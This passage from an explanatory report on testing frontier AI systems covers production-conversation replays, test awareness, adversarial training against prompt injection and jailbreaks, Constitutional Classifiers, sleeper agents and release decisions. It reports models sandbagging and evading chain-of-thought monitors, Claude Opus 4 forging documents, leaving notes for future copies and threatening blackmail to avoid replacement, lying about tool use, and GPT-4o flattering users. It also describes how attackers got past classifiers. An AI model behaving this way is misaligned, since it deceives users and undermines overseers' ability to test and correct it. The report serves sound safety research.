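Jones and colleagues suggested that developers draw those queries from past use. OpenAI described a way to do this, called production evaluations, in December 2025 and tested a fuller version in 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues remove identifying information from ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

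An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. A grading model then measures how often the known kinds occur, and these rates are the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader measures the same failures in real conversations. Comparing the two sets of rates tests the forecast, but both omit any failure that the grader cannot recognise.

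The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are six of the results, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

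| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. The forecasts for calculator hacking and fabricated facts both got the direction of change wrong, while the forecast for lying about tools predicted a threefold increase almost exactly.

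Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's challenging prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the challenging prompts did so in 7.

Guessing that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than that guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no more accurate on average, so the study's main hypothesis failed. The replay did better among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate on 8. Developers most need forecasts for changes this large, but they cannot know beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

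The comparison is more credible than most because the team registered its hypotheses and scoring rules before the release. It revised the forecasts afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Two later corrections to the data both made the results less favourable to the replay.

Most of the largest errors arose because the replay system did not work exactly like ChatGPT. When the researchers removed the effect of this difference by comparing replays only with one another, the largest error caused by using the previous model's conversations was about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

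The study also uses a stricter version of the rule of three. The team searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004 per cent on the rate of any one kind. The researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raise the bound to about 0.003 per cent, or up to 286 incidents in ten million replies.

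A replay can therefore miss failures that are rare but disastrous. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. They suggest including more risky conversations and correcting for this in the calculation, but that works only if the old conversations contain situations that would trigger the failure.

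Replaying old conversations also reveals less about attackers. An old conversation records what someone typed to defeat the old model, and if the new model refuses, the replay can't show what that person would have tried next. The method is best suited to ordinary users, but even for them it generates only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that build up over several turns.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. If an unreleased agent ran its commands on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second model simulate the response to each command. To make the responses realistic, the company gives this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real session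 from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time if the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 per cent if it had them, about the rate expected from guessing.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it by replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Its monitors raised about 53 per cent fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers set different tasks.

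Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with public data. WildChat is a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them to each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat has few of the long sessions with heavy tool use that agents now handle, but a government body or university could use it to compare chatbots from different companies without seeing private logs.

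### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested, more trials reveal almost nothing about how it will behave in use. Even a million clean results would show only that it very rarely misbehaves in tests. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that test awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which look for unprovoked misbehaviour.

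Researchers have several ways to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. They can show the model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test, or they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for remarks about being tested. A broader measure also counts what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the answer. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also look for signs of awareness that don't appear in its written output.

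Williams and colleagues tried the first three on GPT-5.2. When asked, the model classed at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests. It often recognised them by their format, such as a question that read like an exam. It classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. In tests for scheming, which means covertly working against the developer or user, the model showed test awareness in its chain of thought 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use and 0.007 per cent in the replay.

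Spotting a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, and neither proves that the model's behaviour changed. But the large gap between scheming tests and real use shows that such tests put the model in an unusual situation. It may behave better because it expects a grader, or worse because it takes the scenario for a game. So even a failure in such a test can be an unreliable guide to how often the model would fail in real use.

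Training can make models more aware that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the independent evaluator Apollo Research, describes one OpenAI training run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2 per cent in an early version of the model to 20.6 per cent in a late one. Some of the training meant to make OpenAI's o3 behave better also at least doubled its awareness of tests.

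Later models have shown test awareness more often. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, according to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card. In September, the news site Forkast reported that Apollo had found test awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests and methods, so they can't be used to rank the models. They are also likely to miss some cases. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

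Apollo concluded that, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A model is more likely to recognise tests with a conspicuous opportunity to cheat or escape, and those tests matter most. If a model recognises 41.1 per cent of 3,000 tests, discarding those results leaves 1,767 and raises the upper bound only from 0.1 to 0.17 per cent, but this calculation assumes that the model recognises tests at random.

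According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. On most alignment tests, the new model scored about the same as the old one. Mowshowitz considers the equal scores a step backward because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The rising trend makes that assumption a sensible precaution for test designers, but it is a forecast that the card's finding does not establish.

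Test awareness can also make tests of a model's abilities unreliable. A model that recognises a test of its weapons knowledge could deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. In adversarial tests where OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without the monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can do so when told to evade monitoring, but not that it tends to do so otherwise. Test awareness affects jailbreak tests less, because if a model gives working instructions for a weapon, the attack has succeeded whether or not the model thought it was being tested.

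More realistic tests solve part of the problem. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures, GPT-5.2 showed about as much awareness of being tested in replayed conversations as in real ones. Ivanov, an independent author of tests for scheming, reports making his scenarios indistinguishable from real use. He also argues that a model's behaviour in tests is still informative even if the model always suspects a test, provided it cannot tell tests from real use.

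Replays are realistic because they consist of ordinary conversations, but few of those give a model a chance to disable its monitoring or copy itself to another computer. To find out what a model would do with that chance, developers have to invent the situation, and each detail they invent could help the model recognize the test. If a judge can't tell a simulated session from a real one, that is reassuring only if the model being tested is no better than the judge at telling them apart.

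## Whether training on the findings makes models safer

When a red team finds a failure, almost any fix the developer makes will stop the exact attack the team recorded. A good fix also stops attacks the team didn't think of, without making the model much less useful.

### Five ways to repair one flaw

Suppose a tester of the hypothetical hospital assistant uploads a referral letter containing a hidden instruction. The assistant follows it and shows another patient's record.

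The quickest fix is to add a sentence to the assistant's standing instructions telling the model to treat letters as information and never as orders. The hospital can write it in minutes, and it adds only a few words for the model to process with each request. But the model may not follow the sentence, because its flaw is that it follows the wrong instructions.

The hospital could instead remove the tool that opens records or limit it to the logged-in patient's file, but this would make the assistant less useful. For example, a mother might no longer be able to ask about her son's appointment.

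Another option is a classifier that checks uploaded letters. The team trains it on the tester's letter and several thousand variants, labeled harmful, and on ordinary letters, labeled harmless, so that it doesn't learn to block every letter. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model, as Anthropic later did for Claude Fable 5. But the classifier uses computing power on every letter and will sometimes block a harmless one.

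The other two repairs change the model itself, so the hospital needs the developer's help. In fine-tuning, the developer pairs the whole conversation, including the letter, with a correct summary that ignores the hidden instruction. With preference labels, a rater marks the better of two of the model's answers. This is quicker than writing a correct answer, but if raters reward caution too much, the model may learn to refuse to summarize letters at all.

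One example has little effect in either kind of training, so the developer has to generate thousands of variants with different letters, tools and secrets, and pay for a training run. It then has to repeat its earlier tests, because the training may have changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

### Early experiments with adversarial training

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use training to prevent a simple harm. They had a language model continue short story excerpts by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt.

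Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. The contractors then searched for more failures with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each stage, using about 19,000 adversarial examples in all.

Training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a small sample, the worst attack on the first classifier revealed that a character had only one hand left, while the worst on the final one implied that a character's father had died. But the researchers could still produce blatant failures by using different tactics from the contractors.

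On ordinary story text, every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The failures were already so rare that a test of 100,000 snippets could not have detected much improvement. Each version also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. These rejections mattered little because the program could generate another sentence, but a person whose harmless question is blocked is left without an answer.

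The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury. Ziegler acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that they fell well short.

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta automated both the attacks and the training meant to fix the weaknesses they exposed. An attacker model wrote prompts based on its earlier successes, and two scoring models rated the target model's answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target on answers that had scored well on both measures. They started with about 1,700 handwritten prompts and repeated the process for four rounds.

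On a separate set of test prompts, the share of answers that the safety scoring model rated unsafe fell from 31.4 to 4.8 per cent, a reduction of 85 per cent. The share that human graders rated unsafe fell from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent, a little over half. The scoring model had also selected the training examples, so the target model had probably learned to get better scores from it as well as to behave more safely. Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4 per cent on the researchers' own test and barely changed on a public one.

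Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round, although the target still had flaws, because only about 10 per cent of the attacker's prompts still worked, too few for another round of training. *MTSA* (2025) applies similar repeated rounds to conversations with several turns. OpenAI's GPT-Red also trains alongside its targets, on a far larger scale.

### Google's attempt to train away prompt injection

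The closest published case to the hospital's letter is in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simulated agent that had seen a user's passport number, social security number or password reset code. The user then asked it to summarise an email or a calendar invitation written by an attacker. The attack succeeded if the agent used a tool to send the secret to the attacker. Because the attacker didn't know the secret or the earlier conversation, one malicious text had to work across many conversations.

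The team used three automated attacks to find such texts. Tree search and actor-critic both rewrite a message in ordinary language, with actor-critic using feedback from another model. Beam search adds random fragments to a plain request and keeps those that make success more likely. In every setting, at least one attack worked on more than 70 per cent of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

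The researchers first tried eight defences that required no retraining, and most helped only a little. The best was a warning after the untrusted text that told the model not to reveal the user's private information. They then adapted the attacks to each defence. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original.

To train Gemini 2.5, the team generated conversations involving many tools and many kinds of secrets. It gave a model successful attacks as examples and had it write thousands more. To get the desired answers, the team reran the attacked conversations with the warning in place and kept only answers that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. It then fine-tuned Gemini on the conversations paired with these answers. It also used reinforcement learning.

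The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool. These are the attack success rates for stealing a passport number, with each attack adapted to the model it faced:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
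| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After this training, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Beam search almost stopped working, but tree search still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool, which the training had not included.

The new model looked much more secure in a test with old attacks. Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. They say they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had run only this test.

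Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the success rate of tree search in the calendar scenario from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. With the same warning, tree search succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0, which had no training against these attacks. In this scenario, the warning reduced the attack's success much more than the training did. But the warning could also stop the agent from sending a passport number to an airline when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against more complex attacks.

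The comparison cannot isolate the effect of including attacks in the training data, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues believe that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language, so the training may have helped more than the table suggests. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the attack data would have shown how much the training helped.

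Google reports no noticeable loss of usefulness from this training, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That leaderboard would reveal a large general decline, but probably not a new tendency to ignore legitimate instructions in documents.

### Anthropic's classifiers and their successor

Anthropic had also found that what a model learned from fine-tuning on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead built filters to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

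The filters take their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each entry. Automated tools then translate and paraphrase them and wrap them in known types of jailbreak, and the filters are trained on the results. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the list and generate new data.

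One classifier checks the user's request. A second scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

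None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required the same level of detail as an unprotected model, the best participant answered six questions across all attempts.

The focus on universal jailbreaks is based on the idea that building a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needs ten answers and has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation only illustrates the reasoning, because it assumes that the answers are independent and that the attacker cannot keep trying.

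Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the automated judge instead of the safeguards, for instance with answers that scored well because they were very long. One apparent universal jailbreak was a software error that let the model write up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the error.

The researchers replayed a tenth of the participants' requests to compare safeguards. With refusal training alone, 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of requests to Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could not have released it.

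A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

Attackers eventually got past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak from a bounty programme. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further attacks on a first-generation system. Four of them drew answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. These took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attackers hid a request by scattering it in pieces, while others got the model to answer in coded language that looked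 harmless to a classifier that could not see the question.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final design, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. The final decision combines both scores.

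In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got at least half the detail on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Extra computing, relative to first generation | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
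| Final design | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The evidence that this design is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it were as weak as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious flaws on average. Even then, red teamers would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The protected models, the questions and the prizes also varied between tests.

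The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system either. But experts working outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools, and they might also find some in the final design. UK AISI and CAISI also attacked versions of the classifiers.

### How many harmless requests a filter blocks

Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

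The filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent for half of its blocks to be correct. Reducing the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent would avoid blocking about 2,500 harmless requests, whereas perfect detection would stop only one more harmful request. That request could still matter more than the 2,500 harmless ones if it came from someone able to build a weapon, so the developer cannot choose a threshold by counting errors alone.

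At the prototype's refusal rate, Anthropic would have refused 440,000 of every million requests. The second version would have added 3,800 refusals per million. The final design refused 500 per million in total over a month of real traffic, including any harmful requests it caught, so at most 500 were false positives. In this design, a probe sends about 55,000 of every million requests to a larger classifier, which lets nearly all of them through. The probe can be oversensitive because most of its mistakes use extra computing power but don't lead to a refusal.

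Some users are much more likely than others to have a harmless request blocked. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did. A chemistry teacher could therefore be blocked regularly even if the average user never is.

### When attackers adapt to the repair

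In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and used much more computing power, and the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

Two defences that added markers or reminders to the prompt let through about 1 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95 per cent of adaptive attacks. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search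 broke 69 per cent of them.

The trained defences had learned from attacks that their developers collected or generated beforehand. Research on image recognition had already shown that this kind of training fails against attackers who adapt. Training on attacks gives meaningful protection only if the developer searches for new ones throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack the search covers.

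Shi and colleagues had defended imperfect repairs five months earlier. They accept that training alone cannot solve prompt injection, but argue that with several layers of protection, attacks require more resources and are easier to detect. Seven people worked on both papers, so the papers do not represent opposing camps. *The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately ignores how many resources an attack requires and examines only whether an attacker with ample resources can break a defence. It concedes that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

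Some of its attacks also had help that a criminal would usually lack. The attacks on the filters, for example, received the filter's confidence score after each try. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, the attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with that knowledge.

The case for making attacks more laborious is strongest where every attacker has to do the extra work. Someone seeking weapons instructions from a model protected by Anthropic's classifiers may need days to find a working method, and the method can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. A novice might not be able to tell which answers were wrong.

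In prompt injection, one criminal can pay to find a malicious text and then send it to thousands of people. Google's training did not clearly make that search longer. Against Gemini 2.0, tree search needed 2,700 queries to find its best text for email and 4,320 for the calendar. Against Gemini 2.5, it needed 2,160 in each scenario. The best text worked less often on the newer model, but a criminal who sends thousands of emails can tolerate many failures. The hospital would therefore be wiser to restrict access to records than to rely on a model that usually ignores malicious letters.

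### Why some attacks must stay out of training

A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general lesson. If every malicious letter in the training data hides its instruction in the last paragraph, the model may learn to ignore last paragraphs.

A developer can check whether a model has only learned to recognise particular attacks by holding some back from training. Suppose the hospital's red team has 500 letters that worked, and the developer trains on 400 of them. If those 400 now succeed 2 per cent of the time and the other 100 succeed 40 per cent of the time, the model has mostly learned to recognise particular letters, which the 2 per cent figure alone would not have shown.

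If the 500 letters are all variations on a few tricks, a random split will put the same tricks in both groups, so it is better to hold back whole categories. Sharma and colleagues tested their second version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods and disguises absent from its training data. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never gone into training. Shi and colleagues held back tools, conversations and secrets but used the same attack methods for training and testing, so their results give little evidence about new methods.

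Ge and colleagues also trained targets on an attack that adds a string of odd characters to the end of a request. The attack drew the most harmful answers in the first round, but its success dropped sharply once the target had trained on it. That training gave only mediocre protection against attacks in ordinary language, probably because the target had learned to spot the odd strings.

Held-back attacks gradually become a less reliable test as the developer uses the results to make decisions. Cunningham and colleagues chose how much weight to give two combined classifiers by checking which mix did best on the test attacks, so their results overstate how well the combination works. The overstatement is probably small, because equal weights did almost as well.

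Holding attacks back from training to use in a test can also leave the model less safe, because training on them might have improved it. The developer can add them to the training data after the test, but then needs new attacks for the next one.

### When training hides a flaw

Adversarial training can also make a flaw harder to find. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger makes them misbehave. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the planted behaviour could survive fine-tuning, training on human preferences and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

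Training a model on red-team findings can reduce the measured attack success rate to zero without removing a planted behaviour. A red team that doesn't know the behaviour's trigger finds failures only on inputs that resemble the trigger. Training on those failures can teach the model to misbehave only when the real trigger appears.

The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training creates such triggers. The survey links the experiment to later tests by Apollo Research, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it. Nobody had planted that behaviour, but the tests did not examine whether retraining would remove or hide it. OpenAI's o3 is closer to the original concern because it became more aware of tests during some of its safety training.

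A developer that trains a model on failures found in red teaming should measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, both before and after the training. If failures fall while this recognition rises, the model may have become safer, or it may only have become better at spotting tests and behaving well during them.

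## How findings have changed release decisions

After a developer has fixed the problems its red team found and repeated the tests, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Since 2023, the largest developers have written rules for this decision. They have also described several decisions in enough detail to compare the findings, the companies' responses and the reasons they gave.

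### How a safety framework ties a test to a safeguard

In a safety framework, a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its models become capable of particular harms. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Some companies first name a danger and the level of ability at which it becomes serious. Under the policy Anthropic applied in spring 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The companies then test the model for that ability with its refusals removed. If the model reaches the threshold, they may release it only with stronger safeguards, which a red team then attacks to see whether they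 hold. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Testers measure the model's capabilities to determine which rule applies, then attack its safeguards to determine whether the company has met that rule. A mistake in the capability test is more serious because, if testers underestimate the model, the stricter rule doesn't apply and the company doesn't have to build the safeguards it requires.

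Test results often fall close to the threshold for stricter safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. The same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model whose users had scored 42 per cent, with its ordinary safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the agent met that threshold.

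Erring towards caution makes sense when the test is a poor stand-in for the danger. A good written plan is far from a working weapon, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices showed that summer. But the rule works only if the company applies it even when that is expensive, and the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold as models approach it constrains the company less than keeping it fixed, though a company may have good reasons to rewrite one that turned out to be vague. Readers therefore need to see the old wording next to the new.

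A developer with a worrying result can release the model anyway, add safeguards, limit the release to selected customers, retrain the model, delay the release, or combine several of these. The choice depends a good deal on the kind of flaw. Filters and customer vetting help against misuse, which requires a person with bad intentions. They help less if the model itself misbehaves, because it can do damage even while working for an honest customer or the developer's own staff. That kind of flaw calls for retraining, closer monitoring or a delay.

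### GPT-4: release after months of repairs

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested it for harmful behavior. One finding was that an early version would help a user look for dangerous chemicals. Before release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, using a classifier to supply part of the reward. By the company's measure, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

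That figure compares two different models, so it does not isolate what the red team contributed. The decision also came before OpenAI had a safety framework, and no published rule specified which finding would have stopped the release.

### Claude Opus 4: advice against release

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming. Its testers typically give a model a goal and put it in a situation where deceiving people would help achieve it. The early version forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but it found deception at such high rates that it advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even inside the company.

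Anthropic published that advice in its May 2025 system card. Its own testers had seen similar behaviour. They thought the main cause was that early versions followed harmful standing instructions far too readily, partly because the company had accidentally left a set of examples out of the training data. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, in which it believed the problem was largely fixed.

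The explanation is plausible, because a model that obeys any instruction will also pursue a goal too ruthlessly if told to. But Apollo tested a different version from the one Anthropic released, and the card contains no Apollo test of the released version. Repeating the same tests on it would have been the obvious check. Apollo may also have had less influence than it first seems, because Anthropic had noticed the fault itself and might have made the same repair without any advice.

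Other findings about Opus 4 did not change the decision. In one invented scenario, the model was given information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic published this result but still released the model, arguing that such extreme behaviour was rare, was hard to provoke outside scenarios built to leave the model few options, and did not amount to a major new risk.

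### The GPT-4o update: testers overruled

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when this harms them.

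OpenAI gave favorable metrics more weight than its testers' unease and released the ChatGPT update on April 24 and 25. Within days, people were posting examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and later called the launch the wrong decision. One probable cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept it in check.

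People tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model can do better in a trial that measures what people like. The model's sycophancy may have improved the user trial result that led OpenAI to overlook the flaw, so the trial was not independent evidence against the testers' judgment.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would let behaviour problems block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. This is sensible, but one bad launch is not enough evidence to judge how much weight a tester's hunch deserves. That depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published. The more often this happens, the more good updates a tester's veto would block.

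The frameworks were of little use here because they set thresholds for catastrophic harms such as weapons and hacking. A chatbot can flatter a person in a mental health crisis without coming near any of those thresholds.

### Claude Mythos Preview: release to a few

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. The *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Anthropic's previous best model, including in offensive hacking. kenhuangus, who writes the newsletter *Agentic AI*, notes that Anthropic had never before written a system card for a model without releasing it, and reads the card as explaining why the company considered the model too dangerous to sell to the general public.

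Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of security specialists and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone eventually, but repeated in June that it would first need new safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse.

These customers were chosen to give defenders a head start. A model that can find a software flaw is equally useful to someone who wants to repair it and someone who wants to exploit it, so the outcome depends on who finds the flaw first. If defenders have the model for some months before anyone else has a comparable one, they can repair many of the flaws that attackers could have used it to find. The benefit shrinks as soon as a rival releases an equally capable model, and it doesn't reach organisations outside the group.

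This is the clearest case here of a test result keeping a finished model from the public. The decisive finding was a capability rather than a jailbreak. Testers did not have to get past a filter first, because Anthropic did not think it had a good enough one for a model of this kind. The decision covered only customers, and Anthropic's own staff used the model, so any risk of it acting on its own inside the company remained.

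### One model sold in two forms

Two months later, Anthropic had safeguards it was willing to rely on, and on June 9 it launched the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone, and its safeguards passed questions on some subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

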